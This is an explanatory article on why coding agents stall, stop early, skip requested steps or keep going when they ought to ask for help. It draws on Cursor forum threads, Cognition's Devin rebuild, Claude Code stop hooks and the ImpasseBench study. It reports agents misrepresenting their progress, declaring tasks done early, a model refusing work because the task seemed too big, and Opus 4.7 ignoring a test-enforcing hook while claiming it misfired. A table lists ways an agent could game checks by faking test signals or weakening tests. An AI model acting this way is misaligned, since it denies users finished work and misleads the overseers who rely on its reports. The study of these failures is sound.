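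The stalls cost users money because each "continue" sends the conversation to the model again. In *Agent mode cannot be completed smoothly, and sometimes it gets interrupted*, from early 2026, a user said that constant interruptions had doubled their use of Cursor's Ultra packages, from one and a half a month to three. That is the user's own estimate, and their workload may also have grown. Staff had seen similar reports and asked for diagnostics. In *Mandatory "Continue" prompt*, a user who had to type "please, continue" after every edit got no reply from staff.

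### Four explanations from Cursor's staff

When Cursor's staff did suggest a cause, it changed from thread to thread.

A user reported in *Agent finishes code halfway without applying changes* that Cursor's agent planned changes to several files and stopped after the first, with Grok Code, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025, Cursor staff reasoned that a fault shared by three companies' models probably lay in the harness, the software Cursor uses to run the agent. This is sensible, though the models could also share a tendency to stop, since all three companies train on conversation.

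Cursor's Plan Mode has the agent write a plan, which the user starts by pressing "Build". In *Agents executing a plan say they will do something then don't*, the agent stalled at about step 5 of 20, answering each request with something like "Continuing implementation" and then ending its turn. The model's thinking, which the user could read, was about how to tell the user that work was under way, not how to do the work. In January 2026, Cursor staff suspected a prompting issue in Plan Mode. They suggested using the ordinary Agent mode, keeping plans to five to seven steps, or choosing Claude Opus 4.5 if Auto, the setting that picks a model for the user, had picked GPT-5.2. The last suggestion implies that the model may have contributed as well as the prompt.

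A few weeks later, in *Freeze, Loop Agent*, an agent running in Auto kept restating a plan that the user had already approved. Staff replied that Auto's fallbacks to other models can sometimes cause this, and recommended picking a model by hand, such as GPT-5.2, which they had advised the January user to stop using. The user with the looping agent found that Auto had chosen Codex 5.3, and had no further trouble after switching to Composer, Cursor's own model. One user in *Cursor 2.0* blamed OpenAI's model for the stops in Auto and ended them by always using Claude Sonnet.

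Switching to Auto mid-conversation could plausibly cause stalls, because the new model inherits a history that another model produced. The user in *Freeze, Loop Agent* switched to Auto after reaching a usage limit on Claude, possibly within the same conversation. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor engineers Heule and Katz explain that an inherited history is unlike anything the new model saw in training and may include calls to tools it doesn't have. Cursor adds instructions to help the new model take over, but generally recommends staying with one model per conversation.

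By July 2026, Cursor staff were describing early stopping as a general weakness of models. In *Multitask / Agent does not do all*, AndrewC complained that the agent had finished a couple of items and then asked whether it could continue. Staff replied that getting models through long tasks without pausing is "genuinely one of the harder problems". Cursor was working on it for Composer, and meanwhile offered a skill called `/loop` for tasks that tend to end early.

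A user in *Cursor doesn't continously execution* had been told much the same by May. The user had asked the agent to work through 1,000 documents, and it paused after every five to ten. People who replied said models tend to check in during long, monotonous jobs, and one had hit a limit of 40 to 50 songs when getting a model to add them to a playlist outside Cursor. The user suspected a scheduling bug instead, because the agent only announced its next step and never asked for anything. Another user had asked the agent to state its instructions, and the text it gave included an instruction not to end its turn after a partial edit. If that text is accurate, Cursor was already instructing the agent to keep going, and this wasn't enough to prevent the pauses.

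These explanations are unconfirmed. Staff usually gave them in the same message in which they asked for the records of the failed session, and nobody reported in the threads what the records showed. The advice to start a new chat seems to have the most support, because several users found that it worked, at least for a while. Staff told the user in *Freeze, Loop Agent* that an agent caught in this loop tends to stay in it for the rest of the conversation. A full context window could explain that, but the agent could also be imitating its own earlier turns, in which it did one thing and stopped.

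### What Cursor found in its own prompt

The clearest evidence that Cursor's own software caused stops is in its engineering post about OpenAI's Codex models. Cursor (2025) had at one point instructed the model to preserve tokens and not be wasteful. The model became less likely to take on ambitious tasks and sometimes stopped, writing "I'm not supposed to waste tokens". It was able to continue and the user wanted it to, but the instruction could be read as a reason to stop.

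Typing "continue" might not fix this. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the harness's standing instructions over the user's messages, so a standing instruction to be frugal may override a user's request to carry on. Cursor therefore checks its prompt for anything that might contradict what users ask.

A second change may have affected stopping. At the time, Codex models couldn't send the user a normal message until the end of a turn, and could show progress only through summaries of their reasoning. Cursor removed every instruction about communicating with the user mid-turn and found that the final code improved. Cursor doesn't mention stalls here, but a model that must end its turn to send a message might well end it early if the prompt asks for updates. This would fit the January user's agent, which kept promising to report back, although nobody established which model it was.

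The post also describes what happens when a harness loses the model's reasoning. OpenAI's models reason between tool calls, and the harness has to send that reasoning back with each new request. If it doesn't, the model must work out again why it took its earlier steps. Cursor says the results include lost subgoals, worse planning and repeated work. On Cursor Bench, its internal test, GPT-5-Codex performed 30% worse without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had measured a loss of only 3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, and Cursor doesn't state whether its 30% is relative or in percentage points.

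This is the same kind of loss that Anthropic's bug caused in Claude Code the following spring. An agent that has lost a subgoal would probably finish early, not stall, because it has no record of the unfinished work. Cursor set up alerts to catch dropped reasoning but doesn't report that any of its users were affected, so the experiment can't explain the forum threads.

Cursor tried to make Codex act by telling it to assume the user wants code changes unless they ask for a plan or otherwise make clear that they don't. In the same prompt, Cursor told the model that it is "bad to output your proposed solution in a message" and that it should implement the change and try to resolve blockers itself. Cursor uses even stronger wording for its Cloud Agents, which work while the user is elsewhere. Cursor gives no figures for how well these instructions worked, and the forum complaints continued into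 2026.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed in Devin

Devin, Cognition's coding agent, plans and carries out long programming jobs with little supervision. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Cognition found that it couldn't simply replace the old model with the new one. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) explains that this was the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model neared what it took to be the limit, it summarised its progress and hurried to finish, taking shortcuts or leaving work incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

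The model also wrote more notes to itself as the context window filled, and in some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It tended to run several commands at once, which filled the window faster and made it start rushing sooner.

Cognition first prompted the model "pretty aggressively" not to wrap up early. An instruction at the start of the conversation wasn't enough, so Cognition also had to add a reminder at the end of the prompt. A larger context window worked better. Anthropic was testing one of 1 million tokens, five times the usual size, and Cognition turned it on but never let Devin use more than 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

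Anthropic's *Context windows* makes it fairly clear why this would work. With Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's servers automatically insert the total size of the window into the prompt and, after each tool call, a count of the tokens used and remaining. If the count worked the same way with the larger window, it would never have fallen below 800,000 tokens remaining in Devin. The amount of text was the same as it would have been with a 200,000-token limit, so the difference was in the model's estimate of how much space was left.

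Cognition also noticed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong figures were very precise. This is odd for a model that receives an exact count, so the notices don't explain everything. Cognition doesn't describe how it compared the model's estimates with the actual count.

Cognition also does not report how many tasks the model left incomplete before and after the change. The rebuilt Devin scored 12% higher on Cognition's internal tests and ran twice as fast, but those gains come from the new model and the whole redesign. The trick is still better evidence of the cause than anything in the Cursor threads, because it changed little besides the apparent limit.

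Anthropic had presented the model's ability to track its remaining tokens as an improvement that would help it manage long tasks. But the company's prompting advice from that autumn acknowledged that Claude "may sometimes naturally try to wrap up work" near the limit. This can happen even when the count is right, because the model may not have been told that the harness will summarise the conversation and let it continue. Anthropic recommended including this in the prompt, along with an instruction never to stop early because of the token budget.

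That wasn't always enough either. An Anthropic engineer who built whole applications with Claude reports that Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up too soon when the harness summarised old material, because the same agent kept working with a shortened history. Anthropic had to clear the whole context window and start a new agent with a written handover of the work so far. This solved the problem but made runs slower and more complicated, and the new agent depended on the quality of the handover.

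The same engineer writes that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that, in the same harness, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". According to Anthropic's current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the token notices. If that was already true when Anthropic made the comparison, the behaviour may have disappeared because Opus 4.5 didn't receive the notices, rather than because Anthropic trained it out of the model.

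Heule and Katz describe similar trouble with another model, which they don't name. It began refusing work in Cursor as its context window filled, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Changes to the prompt reduced the refusals but apparently didn't end them.

### A time limit that didn't exist

Models can also stop as if they had run out of time when there is no time limit. In *How to get Codex-5.1-Max to finish long tasks?*, a user of OpenAI's own Codex extension describes asking GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to fix all the problems that two code-checking tools had found. The model stopped with more than 20 left and the message "I wasn't able to finish this in the time we have." After the user told it there was no time limit, it eventually worked for a long time and completed the job.

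Nobody in the discussion identified where the model got the idea. One commenter blamed OpenAI, without evidence, for restricting the model to save resources. The model might have picked up the phrase from human writing about deadlines, or from something in its prompt. The report shows that a Codex model could stop for no good reason in OpenAI's own harness, so Cursor's prompt can't explain all such stops.

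### Do harnesses matter much?

NL2Repo-Bench appears to show that the software around the model makes little difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's score varied by only about a point across Claude Code, OpenHands and Cursor. The paper concludes that its results depend mainly on the model. Scores do vary much more between models. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 33.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark.

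But results from one model can't show how harnesses affect others. A footnote in *NL2Repo-Bench* says that Gemini 3 Pro was run in Cursor because it frequently got stuck in loops in OpenHands, which is evidence that the harness can matter a great deal. Even Sonnet 4.5's results differed more between harnesses than its averages suggest. On the ten web development library tasks, it scored 56.9% in Claude Code and 37.3% in OpenHands, though with so few tasks, much of the gap may be due to chance.

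The benchmark also may not have created the conditions for context anxiety. The paper gives Claude's window as up to 1 million tokens, and its estimates for the specification, the code and the conversation in a typical run add up to less than 200,000. If the 1-million-token window was on, Sonnet 4.5 was typically far from its limit, as it was in the rebuilt Devin.

More importantly, two harnesses can produce the same score while failing in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 tasks in each of three harnesses. For either model, the success rate differed by no more than eight percentage points between harnesses, and most of the differences could be chance. But the failures were distributed very differently:

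| Harness | Failures classed as reasoning (Qwen / MiniMax) | Wrong solution submitted | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 20 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 8 |
| OpenCode | 15 / 16 | 0 / 0 | no step limit |
| OpenHands | 3 / 1 | 6 / 8 | 6 / 6 |

Vats and Golev interpret the Goose result as an agent that stops when it is stuck, and the OpenHands result as one that keeps going until it submits something plausible or runs out of steps. On these measures, Goose and OpenCode look much alike and only OpenHands differs, although Vats and Golev treat each harness as having its own pattern. OpenHands solved about as many tasks as the other two, but a user would have a very different experience with it because it seldom gave up and more often submitted wrong code.

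The study may understate the effect, since it used nearly the same standing instructions in all three harnesses. This design removes differences like Cursor's line about wasting tokens.

Other comparisons differ on how much a harness changes the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for open models the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for models in different harnesses. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Stronger models may depend less on their harness, although the Opus range combines two models.

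The largest effect comes from *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), which tested a model under unusually tight limits of 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per task. One version of the harness supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, and three other models also improved without any retuning. Because Lewis introduced both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from dealing with stalls. Few people run agents with so small a window, but long jobs eventually fill large windows too.

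### Separating the model from the harness

Cursor's users mostly compared different models in the same harness and blamed the model that stalled. They would have seen the same result if a prompt written for Claude had happened to confuse GPT-5-Codex. To separate these causes, they also needed to run the same model in different harnesses, for example GPT-5-Codex on the same jobs in Cursor and in OpenAI's Codex.

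Suppose someone gives two models the same 100 jobs in each of two harnesses and counts the stalls. These numbers are invented:

| | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 30 | 5 |
| Claude | 5 | 5 |

The four numbers together show that neither GPT-5-Codex nor Cursor's harness explains the stalls on its own. The Cursor column alone would point to GPT-5-Codex, and the top row alone would point to Cursor. Both can work steadily, but they don't work well together, and rewriting Cursor's prompt for that model would be the obvious thing to try. If GPT-5-Codex stalled 30 times in both harnesses and Claude 5 times in both, the model would be the likely cause. If both models stalled 30 times in Cursor and 5 times in Codex, the likely cause would be the harness.

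A comparison of the two harnesses has to count stalls rather than failed tasks, because Vats and Golev's results show that success rates can hide the difference. Sending "continue" to each unfinished run would help identify the stalls. The tasks must also be long enough, because GPT-5 in the August 2025 thread stalled only after its context window was about half full, and short tasks would not have revealed the problem. Twenty runs are too few, since two stalls in one harness and six in the other could easily be chance.

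Two models can also receive different prompts in what appears to be the same harness. If Anthropic's servers were inserting token notices for Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5, the comparison between them changed the prompt as well as the model. The tester should compare everything each model receives, including text the provider adds.

When the harness contributes to a stall, the next step is to find which part is responsible. The engineer at Anthropic first tried cutting a harness back drastically, but could no longer tell which parts had mattered and went back to removing one at a time. For a stall, the parts to test first are the instructions about saving tokens or reporting progress, the way the harness handles earlier reasoning, and any information the model sees about its remaining context space.

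## Requested steps left out, and scripts that enforce them

A skipped step is easier to miss than a stall because the agent's last message usually reads like a success. The developer may not notice the omission until the code breaks, perhaps weeks later. Studies that rely on developers' objections, such as Tang and colleagues', can't count it until the developer notices.

Telling an agent to keep going doesn't help when it has skipped a step, so developers have tried to make the missing step visible or to stop the agent from finishing without it.

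### GPT-4 Turbo's placeholder comments

The best-known early case involved missing code rather than skipped steps. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, users complained that it had become "lazy". When asked for a complete function, it would write part of the code and leave a comment such as "add logic here" in place of the rest. In December, OpenAI posted on its ChatGPT account that it had heard the complaints, hadn't updated the model since November 11 and hadn't intended the behaviour.

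Paul Gauthier, who develops the open-source coding tool Aider, built a benchmark to measure how often models write placeholders instead of the requested code. He searched popular Python projects for long methods inside even longer classes and collected 89 tasks. In each, the model had to move one method out of its class, turn it into a standalone function and update the calls to it. This takes little thought but a lot of copying, so a model may write "include original method body" instead. A script checked that the class and the new function were about the right size, so a placeholder would fail.

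GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with Aider's usual editing format and left placeholder comments in 12 of the 89 tasks. When Gauthier had it write its edits as unified diffs, the line-by-line format that programmers' tools use to apply changes, the score rose to 61% and placeholders appeared in four tasks. He suggested that a format meant for a program to read discourages the shorthand that people accept in conversation. Pleading didn't help, and a prompt claiming that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the score.

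The 41-point gain is about 36 tasks, but the number of tasks with lazy placeholders fell by only eight. Most of the gain must have come from fixing other failures, such as edits that Aider couldn't apply.

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would complete code more thoroughly, but Gauthier found it lazier than the previous version on his benchmark.

Today's agents run the code they write, so a placeholder is more likely to cause an error that the agent sees and repairs. Early agents could still overstate their progress, and Lynch (2026) recalls in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* that the first one he used, in February 2025, often declared tasks finished when work had barely begun. It is harder to catch an agent skipping a step that leaves no trace in the code, such as running the tests.

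### Do agents follow written rules?

Many projects keep standing rules for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the prompt. "Run the tests before you finish" is a typical entry.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' behaviour on similar tasks with and without such files, and found that agents generally followed them. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The rules clearly influence behaviour, but an average can't show how many runs ignored them. Choosing the right tool is also easier than remembering a final check after an hour of other work.

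*OctoBench* (2026) scores rule-following separately from success at the task. Its 217 tasks have 7,098 checklist items, which cover instructions from sources such as the user, the harness and the project's files. Its toolkit records everything the agent does, so it can detect a skipped step even if the final code is correct. The eight models tested were systematically better at solving the tasks than at following all the rules.

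Full compliance gets harder as the number of rules grows. *OctoBench* averages about 33 checks per task. If an agent satisfied each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 33 in $0.95^{33}$, or about 18%, of tasks. A developer with a long rules file can expect most sessions to break at least one rule, even with an agent that follows nearly every instruction. It makes sense to enforce any rule that really matters outside the prompt.

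### How a stop hook enforces a test run

Anthropic describes Claude Code's hooks as "deterministic control", meaning that certain actions always happen and don't depend on the model's choice. Vanik's stop hook, from the dispute over Claude Code's decline, searched Claude's last message for telltale phrases. A developer who posts on Hacker News as LatencyKills wrote one that checks what Claude has done. It works in four steps:

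1. Claude writes a message with no tool call, which would normally end the turn. Claude Code runs the script first and gives it the location of the session's transcript, and a field showing whether a stop hook has already sent Claude back.
2. The script checks whether Claude has edited a source file since it last ran the tests. If not, the turn ends as usual. This matters because the hook also runs when Claude has only answered a question.
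3. If tests are due, the script refuses the stop. It can do this by finishing with exit code 2 (the number a program returns when it ends) and writing a reason to its error output. Or it can return exit code 0, which normally means success, and print a short piece of structured text in the JSON format with the field `decision` set to "block". LatencyKills chose the JSON.
4. Claude Code passes the reason to the model and calls it again. LatencyKills's message announced that Claude had violated a "MANDATORY TESTING REQUIREMENT". It told Claude to find the project's test command, run it and fix any failures, or to write a test if none existed, and not to claim that the hook was unnecessary.

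The hook script can reliably stop Claude from ending its turn, but it can't make Claude issue a tool call. Claude can respond to the block with another message instead of running the tests. LatencyKills therefore overstated the script's effect in *Ask HN*, a discussion that classicpsy started in March 2026, by saying there was "literally no way" for Claude to avoid running them.

### Opus 4.7 argues with the hook

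On April 24, LatencyKills reported in *Tell HN* (2026) that the script had worked perfectly until Claude Opus 4.7, which routinely ignored it. When he asked why, Claude apologised for claiming that the hook was "firing incorrectly" and said it should have written a test that loaded the page in a real browser. Two turns later, it wrote that it had treated its response as complete and defended its earlier work instead of following the hook. It promised to obey the hook, then ignored it again a few turns later.

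Claude's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, but its claim that the hook was misfiring suggests it received the hook's message and disagreed with it.

Several commenters thought the script was at fault. One said it needed to exit with code 2 instead of 0, which is probably wrong. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script that exits with 0 and prints a valid "block" decision does prevent the stop. The undated *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, from a third party, describes the same rule. According to documentation quoted by another commenter, Claude Code ignores the JSON when a script exits with 2, so changing only the exit code could have made things worse by blocking the stop without giving Claude the reason.

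Another commenter suspected that Anthropic had changed the format of hook replies. A change in April is unlikely, because Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) describes the `decision` and `reason` fields as the method already in use when Anthropic added an alternative in June.

A third objection was that the script's output isn't valid JSON. In the script as posted, the reason runs over several lines, and JSON doesn't allow raw line breaks inside a piece of text. Under Anthropic's current rules, output that begins and ends like JSON but can't be read as JSON doesn't block anything. If the post shows the script exactly, this could explain why Claude was able to finish, but not why the same script had worked before or how Claude knew what the hook required. LatencyKills may have added the line breaks to make the post readable.

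The commenter neckardt suggested that Claude's training was the cause. Agents read web pages and files that may contain malicious instructions, so Anthropic presumably trains Claude to treat text from tools as information, not as orders. If Claude Code delivered the hook's message as a tool result, "RUN THE TESTS NOW" would look like the kind of text Claude has learned to resist. The argument is sensible, but neckardt was guessing about both the training and how the message was delivered. Others blamed the hostile tone and suggested plainly stating that the tests hadn't run and that the message would repeat until they did.

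It is also unclear why the turn ended at all. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic warned developers to check whether a stop hook had already sent Claude back, because otherwise Claude Code could run indefinitely. A script that refused every time should therefore have trapped Claude in a loop. Perhaps the refusal never registered, or LatencyKills interrupted the loop himself. Or his script may have followed Anthropic's advice and refused only once. Opus 4.6 could then have seemed perfectly reliable because it ran the tests after the first refusal, while Opus 4.7 argued and was free to stop on its second attempt. This last explanation would fit everything in the report, but it is an inference because LatencyKills published only the end of the script.

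Running the same script with both models in one version of Claude Code, and logging every refusal by the script, would settle much of this. The model would be at fault if Opus 4.7 still didn't run the tests after a logged refusal. If no refusal was logged, the fault would be in the script or the harness.

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, apologised in the discussion and asked LatencyKills to submit an affected session through the `/feedback` command, but offered no diagnosis.

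### What a stop hook guarantees now

Anthropic has since limited how many times in a row a stop hook can keep Claude from ending its turn. Matins (2026), a newsletter that tracks changes to Claude Code, reported in mid-May that the program would end the turn with a warning after eight consecutive refusals. In the current version, any tool call resets the count, so Claude can keep working under the hook for hours. But if Claude answers eight refusals in a row with only text, the turn ends even if it hasn't run any tests. Users can raise the limit.

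In June, Anthropic added an alternative that lets a script send feedback and keep the turn going without Claude Code labelling the feedback an error. This would suit a reminder to run the tests and may sound less like an accusation, but the model can still ignore it.

If a stop hook's script crashes or its file is missing, Claude can also stop as though the check had passed. For most other hooks that can block an action, developers can tell Claude Code to block the action if the hook fails, but Anthropic excludes stop hooks from this option because Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. By default, Claude Code also cancels a script after ten minutes and ignores its output, so a developer with a slow test suite could lose the check.

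The simplest improvement to LatencyKills's design is to have the script run the tests itself and block Claude from stopping if any fail. Claude then can't skip the test run. It can still ignore the failures, but the developer has a record of them.

### Lists, plans, hooks and loops

Stop hooks are one of several ways to enforce a step. The main difference between them is who does the checking.

| Remedy | What it can verify | How an agent could pass without doing the work |
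|---|---|---|
| Task list | The agent has marked every item as done or dropped | Mark an item as done |
| Plan file with a check for each milestone | The agent has recorded a command and its result | Record a result without running the command, or choose an easy check |
| Stop hook that looks for a test run | A test command ran after the last edit | Run one trivial test, or fake the sign that the script looks for |
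| Loop judged by a second model | The conversation appears to show that the goal is met | Report the expected result convincingly |
| Loop that runs the tests itself | The tests pass | Delete or weaken a test, or write code that handles only the tested cases |

The last column lists weaknesses in the design of each check. It doesn't show how often agents exploit them.

Claude Code can use a hook to run an independent check whenever Claude marks an item on its task list as complete. Anthropic's sample script runs the project's tests and rejects the mark if they fail. Because the check comes soon after the relevant edit, the cause of a failure is easier to find than it would be at the end of a long job. But the hook won't run for a step that Claude never added to the list.

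Plan files suit longer jobs. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives a template for a plan that the agent writes before starting and updates as it works. Each milestone must be independently verifiable, with exact commands and expected output. The template favours results a person can observe, such as a web address that returns "OK", over facts about the code, such as the existence of a particular structure. The agent must split any partly finished task into what is done and what remains, and go on to the next milestone without asking the user for "next steps". OpenAI says that a very similar file let Codex work for more than seven hours from one prompt.

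In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee describes a run of about 25 hours in which GPT-5.3-Codex built a design tool of roughly 30,000 lines. Separate files held the specification, plan, working instructions and progress record. After each milestone the agent had to run its checks and repair any failure before moving on, and the employee reports that it did so every time. He calls the result testable but not ready for production. The run shows that an agent can keep to such a plan for a day. However, it was a single run at a very high effort setting, and nobody repeated it without the files for comparison, so how much the plan contributed is unknown.

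Nothing outside the model enforces these plans. Their main advantage is that the developer can inspect them, since anyone can repeat a recorded command and compare the output. An agent that writes its own plan also chooses its own checks, so a developer should read the checks before the work begins.

Loops take the decision to stop away from the agent. Claude Code's `/goal` command, which Inventive HQ dates to May 11, 2026, lets the user set a condition for finishing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks the condition after each turn and starts another turn if it isn't met. Anthropic says the command is a stop hook in which the small model reads the condition and the conversation so far. The loop also ends if that model judges the goal impossible.

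This model sees only the conversation and can't run anything. Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command* therefore recommends conditions such as "all tests in test/auth pass", because the results appear in the transcript, and warns against "the app is production-ready", which no command can prove. Even with a good condition, if Claude runs the tests, makes one more edit and stops, the transcript still contains a successful test run, and the model could miss that it came before the edit. LatencyKills's script was designed to catch this.

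Codex has a similar feature, for which OpenAI tells users to name one objective, one stopping condition, and the commands or files that will prove progress. Claude Code also has an experimental stop hook that starts a second agent, which can read files and run commands to check the project's actual state. By default, the second agent has 60 seconds, which is enough for a small test suite.

### Passing the tests is not always enough

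The strictest loop runs the tests itself and restarts the agent until they pass. The agent can't pass this check just by claiming to be finished, but it may be able to change the tests. Developers can use another hook to block edits to the test files. Anthropic warns that a hook that checks only Claude's editing tools will miss changes made through shell commands, and suggests scanning the project for changed files at the end of each turn. However, some tasks require changing the tests. If the developer asks for `parse_date` to be renamed `parse_timestamp`, tests that call the old name have to change, and a loop that blocks those edits can never succeed.

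The tests may also be wrong. In the March discussion, classicpsy asked LatencyKills what his tests were based on. If Claude misunderstands a request and writes a test based on that misunderstanding, the test will pass despite the mistake. LatencyKills replied that his hook ran the project's existing tests, which avoids the problem for old behaviour. But he also suggested using a hook to make Claude write a test for every new feature, and the April script prompted it to write one where none existed. The problem remains in those cases because Claude writes both the code and the test.

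Some requested steps, such as "Read the design document before changing the billing code," produce no result that a script can judge. A script can confirm that the agent opened the file, but not that it used what it read. *OctoBench*'s records of each run have the same limit. Scripts also can't check rules that ask for care instead of an output. For such steps, the developer can ask the agent to list which requirements in the document affected its changes, then check a few of them by hand.

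## ImpasseBench: agents that carry on when they should ask

Persistence instructions, stop hooks and loops all keep an agent working, which helps only if the agent can still make progress. If it has no permission to change the file it is supposed to fix, someone else has to grant that permission, and further attempts waste time and money. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do in this situation, using their benchmark ImpasseBench, which appeared in October 2026.

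### Twelve obstacles

ImpasseBench starts with 102 tasks from ten Python projects. In each task, the agent has to repair a bug it could normally fix without help. The researchers then add one of twelve obstacles.

| Kind of obstacle | Number | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent may not write to the source code | Check for a permitted way to recover, then ask for help |
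| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Finish the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The environment rejects two calls, then recovers | Try again and carry on |
| No bug to fix | 1 | The code already works | Check, then report the mismatch |

Because of this mix, an agent can't do well by always asking for help or never asking. It fails the tasks with temporary faults if it asks at the first error, and it can't get past the lasting barriers if it never asks.

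Eight models attempted each task once with each obstacle that applied to it and once with none. They then repeated these runs with an extra tool for calling a human, bringing the total to 19,371. Each run was limited to 80 steps. This was enough for ordinary work, since 98.5% of runs with no obstacle or only a temporary one ended within the limit.

Even without the extra tool, an agent could stop honestly. It ended a run by calling the `task_complete` tool, which let it say that it hadn't verified its work and explain why.

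### Marking the step at which the agent has seen enough

A single error message rarely shows that an agent needs help. ImpasseBench therefore defines, for each obstacle, what the agent must have observed before it has good reason to ask. If a package is missing, the agent must have seen the import fail and then failed to install the package. If the agent has lost its connection to the environment, it must have seen three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two failed calls.

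A script compares these rules, which the agent never sees, with the record of each run. It marks the first step at which the agent has seen everything required, called $t^*$. Chen and colleagues use it to define two errors:

- A premature handoff is stopping before $t^*$ when the barrier is lasting, or before trying again when the fault is temporary.
- Over-persistence is continuing after $t^*$ when only outside help can restore progress.

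They measure over-persistence by counting the tool calls after $t^*$, written $N_{\text{post}}$, and comparing them with the steps the agent had left:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{post}}}{80 - t^*}$$

In one task, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a library for reading database queries. The source folder was read-only and belonged to root, the administrator account. After the agent's edit failed, either a refused attempt to change the permissions or a check of the folder's owner was enough to show that someone with more authority had to step in. The paper's introduction puts this point at step 5, but its detailed record of the run puts it at step 13. By that record, the agent made 67 more calls and used up its budget, so $S = 67/(80-13) = 1$.

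When the same model had the tool for calling a human, it had enough evidence by step 12 to recognize the impasse, but it didn't ask for help until step 43. Its request named the locked folder, asked for permission to write to it, and explained that work could resume once the files were writable. By then it had made 30 calls after $t^*$, so $S = 30/68$, or about 0.44.

### A third of blocked runs used up the budget

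Without the extra tool, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the 4,344 runs with a lasting barrier, yet 33.5% of these runs used up the budget. Agents had enough evidence at step 7.5 on average, then made about 39 more calls. Only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps of $t^*$.

Some of those calls may have been reasonable, since $t^*$ is a reference point, not a deadline. It is also doubtful that the agent needed help with one of the six barriers, the missing package, because it could still edit the code. In a later experiment on other tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired at least 46 of 100 programs with a package missing, and never asked for help. But missing packages account for only 264 of the 4,344 runs, so they can't explain much of the over-persistence.

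In the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent saw enough both with and without the tool, the tool cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls after $t^*$ fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents also sometimes tried unauthorised workarounds, always after $t^*$, and the tool cut the share of runs in which they did so from 3.89% to 0.68%.

The averages hide large differences between models:

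| Model | Budget used up, without → with tool | Calls after $t^*$, without → with tool | Runs in which it called a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 66 → 36 | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 68 → 23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 60 → 29 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 1% | 56 → 14 | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% → 0% | 22 → 18 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% → 0% | 15 → 14 | 20% |
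| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 11 → 4 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 10 → 2 | 94% |

Over-persistence therefore varies by model. The two GPT-5.6 models always stopped on their own, while Haiku and Kimi almost never did without the tool. When the environment had stopped responding for good, 79% of Kimi's calls after $t^*$ exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's.

The agents received the tool together with instructions to use it for lasting problems they couldn't resolve, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Since every agent could already end a run honestly, much of the effect may have come from the instructions making it clear that an unfinished task was acceptable.

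### What happens after the call

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 of the agents' requests for help, and no humans checked the ratings. It rated 74.1% as giving the reader enough to start work. Almost all of them identified the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely. A developer might learn that the folder was locked without learning whether the agent had already written part of the fix.

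For Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used the tool, the researchers added a monitor to the harness. When the monitor detected a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused permission change, it listed these observations for the model and offered a partly completed request form. On 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with lasting barriers, calls for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Because a script removed the barrier after each accepted call and let the agent continue, the share of tasks solved also rose, from 7.6% to 21.8%.

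### Calling a human too early

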